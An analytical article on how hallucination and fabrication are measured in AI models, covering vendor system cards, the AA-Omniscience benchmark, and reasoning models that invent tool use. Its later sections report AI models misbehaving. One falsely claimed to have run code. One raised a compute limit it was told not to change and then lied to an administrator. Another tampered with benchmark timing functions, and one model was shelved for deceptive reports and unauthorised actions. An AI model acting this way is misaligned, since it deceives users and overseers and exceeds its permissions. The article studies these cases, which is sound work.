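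Real conversations are a better guide to everyday use than trivia questions, but choosing them by their failures favours newer models. Suppose two models each make an error on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a set of only the prompts where the older model failed, the newer one will fail about 10% of the time and look far more reliable than the older one, even though their overall error rates are the same. This could exaggerate Astra's lead if many of the flagged replies came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models". In the same card, OpenAI acknowledges the problem for a different test, a set of adversarial prompts. It says the earlier models' poor results are expected because it designed the prompts to defeat them.

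Users also flag only the errors they notice, so convincing fabrications are less likely to enter the test. Training may worsen this bias, since Wen and colleagues found that it can make false answers more convincing to human evaluators. Counting any error in the reply partly corrects for this, but only if the grader finds errors that the user missed.

OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations prone to hallucination. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could search the web. Web search could affect the error rates more than the change of model, since it halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on *HalluHard*.

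On 22 September, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both made substantially fewer factual errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts, but their answers were also much shorter. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, Sol's answers were about 45% shorter on average and Luna's about 35% shorter.

If the replies to flagged conversations became shorter too, some of the improvement may simply be due to the models making fewer claims. Shorter answers can also leave out things the user needs. OpenAI links shorter answers to lower scores on HealthBench, where Sol lost 3.8 points and Luna lost 1.3.

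Answer length is a less likely explanation for Astra's improvement. Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench with answers of nearly the same average length (1,760 characters, against 1,764 for Sol).

For all three GPT-6 models, the improvement was largest at the settings that allow the least time for reasoning. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that its lowest reasoning settings account for the vast majority of use, so the gains may be greatest at the settings people use most.

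### A hallucination rate that was not about facts

Newspapers quoted a number from a different test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, as if the benchmark covered all the model's errors.

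The benchmark almost certainly covers something narrower than fabrication in general. OpenAI lists it in a table about alignment, next to tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. The accompanying text says Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities in one evaluation, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. A model that claims it can open a file when it can't is fabricating, but the score doesn't measure whether it will invent a birthday or a court case.

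The same table leaves this row blank for Anthropic's and Google's models, although it gives scores for some of them on other tests. OpenAI notes that its published scores are each model's best at any reasoning setting, so someone using a faster setting may see more errors.

### An update that raised the error rate

Developers also update models after release, and the updates don't always reduce errors. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 Luna in the free version of ChatGPT to make its replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's addendum to the system card shows that the updated version had higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six measures. The rates were still lower than for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI again published the rates only in a chart.

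This is closer to a controlled comparison than most of the others, because the two versions share a name and appeared three weeks apart. Length is also unlikely to explain the increase in errors, since answers to the health questions became about 12% shorter, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. If each claim had stayed equally reliable, shorter replies would have contained fewer errors. The update probably made individual claims less accurate, although OpenAI measured length and factual errors on different tests.

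OpenAI's description doesn't let outsiders establish the cause. Training the model to be brief may have led it to drop qualifications that had kept its statements true, or other changes in the update may be responsible. But the case does show that a developer can knowingly release an update that makes a popular model less accurate while improving something else that users want.

The model's name doesn't reliably identify what OpenAI tested. In the September card, GPT-6 Luna's answers to the same set of health questions averaged 1,255 characters, little more than a third of the length reported for the ChatGPT version of 7 October. Either the model or its settings had changed considerably.

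### Tests that change or disappear

The Astra card does not report a PersonQA score, so readers cannot use that test to check whether OpenAI has reversed the setback of April 2025. The card's only test of factual hallucination is the one based on flagged conversations, and it compares Astra only with recent models. Nobody outside the company can run PersonQA on Astra, because they do not have the questions.

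Developers have good reason to replace a test when models answer nearly all of its questions correctly or when its questions may have leaked into training data. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare safety scores across cards. For example, in the card's original text, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the time on a test of whether models try to get round a refused command. In an appendix added less than three weeks later, after OpenAI had slightly updated the test, the rate was 7.3%, a larger relative change than many of the improvements companies announce.

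Developers also make mistakes in testing their own models. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores in September after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly. Astra's score on the version of HealthBench for clinicians rose from 63.4% on the launch page to 64.7% on the corrected card. The error had made the model look slightly worse, and OpenAI disclosed it. When a test is private, outsiders depend on the company to find such errors.

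Some faults don't show up in a count of false statements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's blog post about Anthropic's November 2026 system card, quotes the company's assessment of how Claude Mythos 5.2 helped teams of scientists. Anthropic found that the model cited literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated how new its ideas were. Checking only whether the cited papers exist would miss both problems.

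OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. This is a related problem because a report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

### Comparisons with competitors

Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 set up for lawyers, made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5. The test was LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal assignments from Harvey, a legal software company.

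The percentage means little without the underlying error rates. If Claude Opus 5.5 made one material error per assignment, Astra for Law made one in every 20 assignments, which many law firms would find worrying. If Opus made one error in every ten assignments, Astra for Law made one in every 200. In the second case, Opus would make about 12 errors in a single run of the test and Astra for Law fewer than one, so a couple of errors either way would change the result.

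OpenAI also chose what to compare. Astra for Law includes a search index of legal sources and instructions for legal reasoning. Unless Opus had something equivalent, the result reflects the quality of the search as well as the model. Anthropic also had a newer model than Opus, Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as better than Opus 5.5 on almost everything Anthropic tested. OpenAI compared pass rates on the same legal test against Fable 5.2. Harvey, the company behind the test, also has a connection to OpenAI, since its head of applied research had praised the earlier GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page.

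The legal test nevertheless has a stricter scoring rule than most benchmarks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, however good the rest is. But the work must also meet every requirement of the assignment to pass, so a model that admits it can't find a required precedent will probably fail too. A model that invents one can pass if the grader doesn't notice.

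To compare companies' models fairly, someone other than the developers has to give them all the same questions under the same conditions, as Artificial Analysis does. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model came first on Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and hallucination, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

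## What independent benchmarks show across model generations

Artificial Analysis has tested models from many companies for fabrication since November 2025, long enough to cover several generations from the same developer. Its AA-Omniscience test counts wrong answers separately from abstentions, so its results show whether a newer model answers more questions correctly, abstains more often instead of guessing, or both.

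### The AA-Omniscience test

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, software engineering, and science. A program wrote them from authoritative publications. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard. The models cannot search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

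The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for abstentions and partly correct answers. The result is scaled to run from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or if it never answers. A score of zero would have placed fourth among the 36 models in the launch results.

Artificial Analysis also publishes the conditional hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model so far, at 57%, with a net score of 20. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, its hallucination rate was about 86%. The two percentages add up to 143%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, and 86% of 43 is 37. Out of every 100 questions, then,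 it answered 57 correctly and 37 wrongly, and on the other six it abstained or was partly correct. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives the net score of 20. (The article gives the 86% for the "high" reasoning setting and the other figures for "xhigh", but the arithmetic shows that the rate at "xhigh" must have been about the same.)

The conditional rate can also rise when a model gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. If its successor learns the answers to those last 30, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and the conditional rate rises from 50% to 100%.

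### Results on the original questions

At launch, only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues attributed Claude 4.1 Opus's lead to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 mainly to their accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% of questions and had a conditional rate of 48%, for a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 was right on 39%, but its conditional rate was 81%, so its net score was well below zero. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mostly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's.

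The next table tracks three companies' models on the original questions, with each model at a high reasoning setting if it had one. Most of the figures come from results Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026. The share of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 and the conditional rate of Claude Opus 5 are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Conditional rate | Net score |
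|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 35% | 45% | 69% | −11 |
| OpenAI o3 | 38% | 54% | 87% | −15 |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 32% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 45% | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 60% | 13 |
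| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | about 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | about 62% | 37 |

The results for o1 and o3 support OpenAI's finding that o3 hallucinated more. From o1 to o3, accuracy rose by about four points and wrong answers by about eight. A different organisation found this pattern with different questions, so a change in OpenAI's private test is a less likely explanation. But AA-Omniscience also denies models web access, which may put o3 at a disadvantage.

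Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the opposite change. It was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave little more than half as many wrong answers, which doubled its net score. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in the same way. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1 abstained far more than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 reversed most of that increase. GPT-5.5 scored well because it answered many more questions correctly.

Claude Opus 5 had a much higher conditional rate than Opus 4.7, but its wrong answers rose only from about 20% to 24% of all questions, while its correct answers rose by about 15 points. The conditional rate alone would make it look far less reliable than Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its methodology in August 2026, so small differences between Opus 5 and earlier models may not mean much.

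By that month, Jackson and colleagues ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 65% accuracy and a net score of 43. By September, they ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model at 67%, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrong. Astra was not among the three most accurate models, the third of which scored 65%, so it must have answered no more than about 21% wrong.

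### New questions in October 2026

Version 1.1 of the test has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had already made public. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Version 1.1 uses a different grading model from the one used at launch. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

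Most models score lower on the new version because it is harder. A chart that joined the two series would therefore show a decline in late 2026 caused only by the harder test. Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46, but this isn't evidence of improvement, since both scores are for the same model.

At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. With 3,000 questions, the sampling error in a score like Fable's is about 1.5 points, so the order of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance. The ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, which came out later that month.

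Artificial Analysis has published some of the new questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two groups were almost identical, with an average difference of 0.2 points, which shows that the public questions are a fair sample. Comparing the two scores isn't yet a good check for leaked answers, because developers had little time to train on the new questions. If a model later does much better on the public questions, it may have been trained on them.

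The list of lowest hallucination rates is harder to interpret than the list of net scores. In August and September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, led it with a rate of 1%, most likely because it declined to answer almost everything. In March, Claude 4.1 Opus was first with 0%, although its rate at launch was 48%. The full March data has no entry for that model, so the zero probably stands for a missing value.

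### Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional rate, at 4%. Fable's net score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Argon's accuracy is reportedly 48.3%, which implies that it answered about 2% wrongly. That accuracy is consistent with Argon's absence from the top three, because at a 4% conditional rate, an accuracy above about 49% would have given it a higher net score than Fable's.

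The table compares the two models under different penalties for a wrong answer. It includes Gemini 4 Carbon, whose net score of 54 and conditional rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 48 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 42 | 45 |

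Fable answered about 40 more questions per hundred than Argon and got half of the extra ones right. It therefore leads by 20 points when errors carry no penalty, ties when an error loses one point, and trails by about 40 when an error loses three. A student checking ideas against a textbook might prefer Fable, but someone who can't check the answers would be much better off with Argon.

Carbon's results suggest that a model can avoid wrong answers without losing as much accuracy as Argon did. Carbon scores higher than Fable when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, and higher than Argon until the penalty exceeds about four points.

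Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 with a "default fallback", meaning that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer some requests in its place. The score therefore measures the two models together, and it is a weaker measure of Fable 5 itself if Opus 4.8 answered many of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its Intelligence Index, a widely followed overall ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and one minus the conditional rate for another 5%, so with the figures above, Argon earns about 9.6 points and Fable about 8.3. For a model with 50% accuracy and a conditional rate of 50%, a guess is worthwhile under these weights only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues had called for prominent leaderboards to penalise guesses, and this index does so. But another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's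 Last Exam that scores only correct answers, so a developer who wants a high ranking still has some reason to make models guess.

### Tests that rank models differently

SimpleQA Verified, Google researchers' revised set of SimpleQA questions, also tests memory. Its main score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. If AA-Omniscience used that formula, Fable would score about 72 and Argon about 64, although their net scores are the same. With the harmonic mean, a model gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current score. Argon would gain from guessing above a 32% chance, whereas the net score makes a guess worthwhile only above 50%. Ranking models by SimpleQA Verified's main score therefore gives more weight to what they know than to whether they hold back when unsure.

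FACTS, from Google DeepMind, covers more ground, combining questions answered from memory, questions that need a web search, questions about images, and long answers that must rely only on a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro came first when Google released the full set in December 2025. On AA-Omniscience, the same model was also among the leaders for accuracy, but its conditional rate of 91% was worse than that of most models. These results are compatible because a model can have high average accuracy and still often answer wrongly when it doesn't know. The FACTS result is also weaker evidence than a win on an outside test would be, because Google made both the model and the benchmark.

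HalluHard is closer to ordinary use. It consists of multi-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and coding, and models must cite sources for factual claims. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on this test, so a ranking of what models remember may be a poor guide to which assistant is more reliable with web search.

The software company Vectara asks models to summarise documents and uses a detection model to find content the documents do not support. In January 2025, it reported a hallucination rate of about 14% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and about 4% for DeepSeek-V3. On AA-Omniscience, the two had nearly the same conditional rate (90% and 89%), and R1 gave slightly fewer wrong answers because it was more accurate. Long reasoning may help a model recall a fact but also make it more likely to add unsupported material to a summary, so neither test alone is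 enough to determine which of the two fabricates more. This may also partly explain why Li and Ng disagreed with Yao and colleagues about the same two models.

### Whether newer reasoning models fabricate more

Many models have a version that reasons before answering and one that does not. The table compares five such pairs using the March 2026 results. Wrong answers are again calculated as a share of all questions.

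| Model, without → with reasoning | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29% → 38% | 64% → 32% | 90% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% → 46% | 45% → 32% | 75% → 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% → 33% | 71% → 54% | 93% → 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 34% | 37% → 42% | 48% → 65% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% → 27% | 52% → 69% | 66% → 95% |

Reasoning made all five models more accurate. It also made GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 more likely to abstain, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6 less likely. If reasoning itself caused fabrication, we would expect wrong answers to change in the same direction in every model. The differences between developers suggest that the details of training matter more than reasoning itself, though comparing finished models can't identify which details.

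More reasoning doesn't always help, even within one model. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning setting from medium to its highest increased correct answers from 38% to 44% of all questions, but it also increased wrong answers from 38% to 45%. The model attempted more questions, and slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right.

Accuracy has risen fairly steadily. The best score on the original questions went from 39% at launch to 57% in April 2026 and 67% in September. Models' tendency to abstain has not risen as steadily. It increased sharply from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Newer reasoning models therefore do not consistently fabricate more, at least on short questions answered from memory. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than o1 or o3 because it answered more questions correctly, but on the remaining questions it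 was about as likely as o3 to give a wrong answer.

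## Invented actions and tool use

Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience check a model's claims about the world but not its claims about its own work, such as that it ran a program, read a file or passed every test. These claims matter more as people give models longer tasks and read only the final report.

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, outside software carries it out, and the result goes into the transcript that the model reads before it continues. If the transcript contains no request to run the tests, the model didn't run them, and establishing that takes no knowledge from pretraining. Ignorance of the world therefore can't explain a false claim of this kind, and the theorem about rarely seen facts doesn't apply. To be honest, the model should write that it didn't run the tests, or that it had no way to, rather than "I don't know".

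### What o3 claimed to have done

In April 2025 the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, based on early access to OpenAI's reasoning model. Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations and used software to search the transcripts for odd behaviour. Some of the prompts came from people, and others came from AI agents set up to draw out false claims. The researchers had given o3 no tools, so any claim to have run code was false.

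o3 often made such claims anyway. It described running code on a laptop of its own, outside ChatGPT, and copying the results into its reply. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. o3 supplied a long number and, when pressed, claimed to have tested it with a program and showed the supposed output. The number was divisible by three. o3 then blamed a typing error, insisted that it had generated a genuine prime, and explained that the prime was lost because it had already closed the program.

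A programmer who had really lost a number might write much the same thing. Pretraining text contains many reports by people who ran the code they describe, so a model that imitates them will also describe running code. This explanation could apply to any language model, but Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, falsely claimed to use a code tool more often than OpenAI's GPT-series models did. Transluce suggested two causes specific to reasoning models.

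Training that rewards only the outcome may encourage a model to simulate a tool if that helps it reach the right answer. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reasoning models lose access to their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. If the user then asks how the model got a number, the model has the number but not the working, and it may make up a plausible account. This explains invented accounts of past reasoning better than it explains o3's claim to have used a laptop. Even without its earlier reasoning, o3 still had access to the conversation, which gave it no tools.

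Missing reasoning also doesn't easily explain a case in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent task, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the model claimed to have stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation of how the task had succeeded. Apollo had strongly nudged the model towards its goal, so the case shows that the model can do this under pressure, but not how often it does.

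### What the checker sees

Outcome rewards can encourage false reports even if nobody wants them. Suppose a model without a code tool writes eight replies to a hard calculation. In four of them it writes out a program and makes up the output, which helps it get three right. In the other four it answers directly and gets one right. The table shows how GRPO would weight these replies under two checkers, one that grades only the answer and one that also reads the tool log and deducts a point if a reply reports a run that isn't in the log.

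| Replies | Score, answer only | Advantage | Score, log also checked | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 claim a run, right answer | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 claims a run, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 claims no run, right answer | 1 | +1 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 claim no run, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the first checker, replies that claim to have run a program have an average advantage of +0.5, so training makes the claim more common. The average advantage is −0.5 with the second checker. The model could earn a higher reward by working through the imaginary program and describing this as a calculation by hand, which would keep the accuracy and avoid the deduction.

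If pretending made no difference to accuracy, the first checker would neither reward nor penalize it on average, and false claims would persist. A human rater or reward model that reads only the final message can do more harm by rewarding false claims, because "all tests pass" looks better than "I couldn't run the tests".

A log of a model's actions is better evidence than a grader usually has for a claim about the world, but someone still has to read it closely. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, asked o3 to make a piece of software run faster. According to OpenAI, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. The log of such an attempt would show that the timing test ran and gave an excellent result, so a checker would also have to notice that the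 model had replaced the timing functions.

### Reasoning training and invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test called SimpleToolHalluBench to find out whether training models to reason makes them invent tools. They used ChatGPT to write two requests for each of 296 tools, and human reviewers checked them. Each request requires the tool, which the tested model never has. In the no-tool test, the user asks for the tool by name and the model has no tools. A model fails if, for example, it makes up a clock function and the time it returned. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

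The distractor test counts invented actions together with cases where the model really used a tool but chose the wrong one, such as a calculator for a weather question. The no-tool test is therefore the better measure of invented actions, although the user's request encourages them by implying that the tool exists.

Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with the same data, reward and settings. Only one version had to reason before each action. They then tried two fixes on that version: an instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide, and DPO on examples in which the preferred response admitted that a tool was missing or, if the tool was available, called it correctly.

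| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failures, no tool | Failures, distractor | Tool-use reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The reasoning version got much better at using real tools, but when a tool was missing, it nearly always invented one. Its general ability to follow instructions declined only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval. Its score on a separate test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so a developer looking at ordinary benchmarks would have seen an improvement.

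Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, rather than reinforcement learning in general, is most closely associated with the increase. But the version without reasoning also learned far less, with its reward rising by 0.06 compared with 0.23 for the reasoning version. For each 0.01 of reward gained, failures on the no-tool test rose by about 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 points without it, so the extra learning probably accounts for only part of the gap.

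They also trained the model on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which involve no tools. Failures on both tests rose steadily as training went on. Ravikumar blames the lack of reward for declining, and suggests that the model learns to always produce something and carries the habit over to requests it should decline. If so, inventing tools is related to the loss of abstention that Shi and colleagues found after mathematical training. But the tool-use experiment suggests that the reward isn't the whole explanation, because the same reward did much less damage without reasoning.

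The evidence from finished models is more mixed. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model failed the no-tool test 74.3% of the time, against 34.8% for the ordinary assistant. Two newer Qwen3 models let the user switch reasoning on or off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, switching it on raised no-tool failures from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests out of 296, and distractor-test failures from 36.2% to 56.8%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, failures rose by about four points on each test. Failures rose in every comparison, but the low no-tool rates show that a model can reason without often inventing tools.

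Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after mathematical training on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. The drop could be a side effect of unfamiliar requests rather than damage specific to tool use, and the researchers don't present it as a complete causal account.

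The paper describes the loss of usefulness from the fixes as unavoidable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two methods. DPO removed about half of the reward that reinforcement learning had added, and the model still invented tools more often than it had before that training. But both fixes were applied after the harmful training, and the paper did not test what would happen if the reinforcement learning itself included tasks with missing tools.

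### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that some tasks were impossible. It disabled tools, set coding tasks that depended on a missing network connection or missing hardware, and removed important content from requests. Such tasks are easier to grade because the developer made them impossible and therefore knows that any claim of success is false.

The table combines two of OpenAI's system cards. The first compares GPT-5 with o3, and the second, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1. All four are versions that reason before answering. OpenAI's "deception" rates count replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. When an image is missing, the second card counts any attempt to answer as deception.

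| Test | Kind of prompt | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Built to provoke | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | Built to provoke | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing images | Built to provoke | 87% | 9% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Missing images, strict answer format | Built to provoke | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient format | Built to provoke | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
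| Prompts like those that led to deception before | Selected from use | – | – | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| ChatGPT conversations | Ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

o3 answered questions about images it had never received 87% of the time, and GPT-5 cut this by about nine-tenths. In ordinary conversations the rate fell by a little over half. A smaller fall is what one would expect if the training worked best on situations like those it had included, although the two kinds of figure also count different things. In ordinary use, OpenAI counts invented facts and citations, overconfident answers and claims to be working in the background, as well as false reports about tools. The 2.1% is therefore not the rate of invented actions alone.

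OpenAI gets the figures for ordinary use from another model that reads the reasoning and flags replies that conflict with it. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. A larger share of flags may be wrong in ordinary use, where deceptive replies are rarer. The method also depends on the reasoning showing the conflict. If a model falsely claims in both its reasoning and its reply that it ran a program, the two agree, and only the tool log shows that the claim is false.

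GPT-5.2 was deceptive less often than GPT-5.1 in ordinary use, but more often on two kinds of test designed to provoke deception, one using missing images and the other using coding tasks. OpenAI traced part of the increase for missing images to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as a single integer. The model followed the format, which left no room to mention that the image was missing. But the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. On some of the coding tasks, where the request didn't match the existing code, GPT-5.2 tried to write the entire program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt instead of claiming success without one.

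OpenAI changed the method again for its 2026 models. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took conversations that resembled recent use of GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and checked the new replies for deception. This can reveal problems before release, but an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the method tests less directly how the new model reports on a long task of its own.

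OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, some kinds of deception were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. Invented facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that its removal of personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. OpenAI also replayed coding work by its own staff up to a certain point and let each model continue with simulated outside tools. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. Among other things, it more often acted as though existing work was its own. Both cards show the deception rates only in charts.

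OpenAI trained both o3 and GPT-5 to reason with reinforcement learning, yet GPT-5 made far fewer false reports, so more reasoning training doesn't necessarily produce more invented actions. A likely reason for the drop is that OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, but it also changed other things between the two models and hasn't published a version trained without that reward.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

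On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

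False reports thus contributed to the decision, but how much they mattered compared with the unauthorised actions isn't public. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. The press accounts also give no rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misreported its actions in one test in ten or one in a thousand, or how its results compare with those of models OpenAI did release. The problems came up in internal tests, so they don't show how often the model would have misled people in ordinary use.

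The cause was also still unknown when the news broke. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at handling complex jobs on its own and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Training against laziness could in principle encourage false reports, if the grader penalizes a model for admitting that work is incomplete but doesn't catch it falsely claiming to be done. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened. It told reporters that the case was separate from its pause in training earlier that month, which came after an agent escaped its internet restrictions.

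OpenAI kept the underlying model for future versions of GPT-6. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Correcting false reports this way would require a grader that compares the model's account of its work with the log.

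## Fabricated citations in courts and scholarship

Invented sources are much easier to check than invented actions, so they are the best-documented kind of fabrication. Some researchers ask models for references and look up each one, which measures how often a model invents a source. Others count the invented sources in court filings and published papers, but those counts also depend on how many people use models and how carefully they check the output.

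### Easy to invent and easy to check

Citations follow a fixed format. An American case citation, for example, gives two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model that has learned the format can fill each place with something plausible, but most of the combinations will not exist. If there are 200 plausible claimants and 20 plausible airlines to sue, they make 4,000 possible case names, of which perhaps a few dozen are real. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects such cases, says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always look alike, so a model can follow the template and produce a fake.

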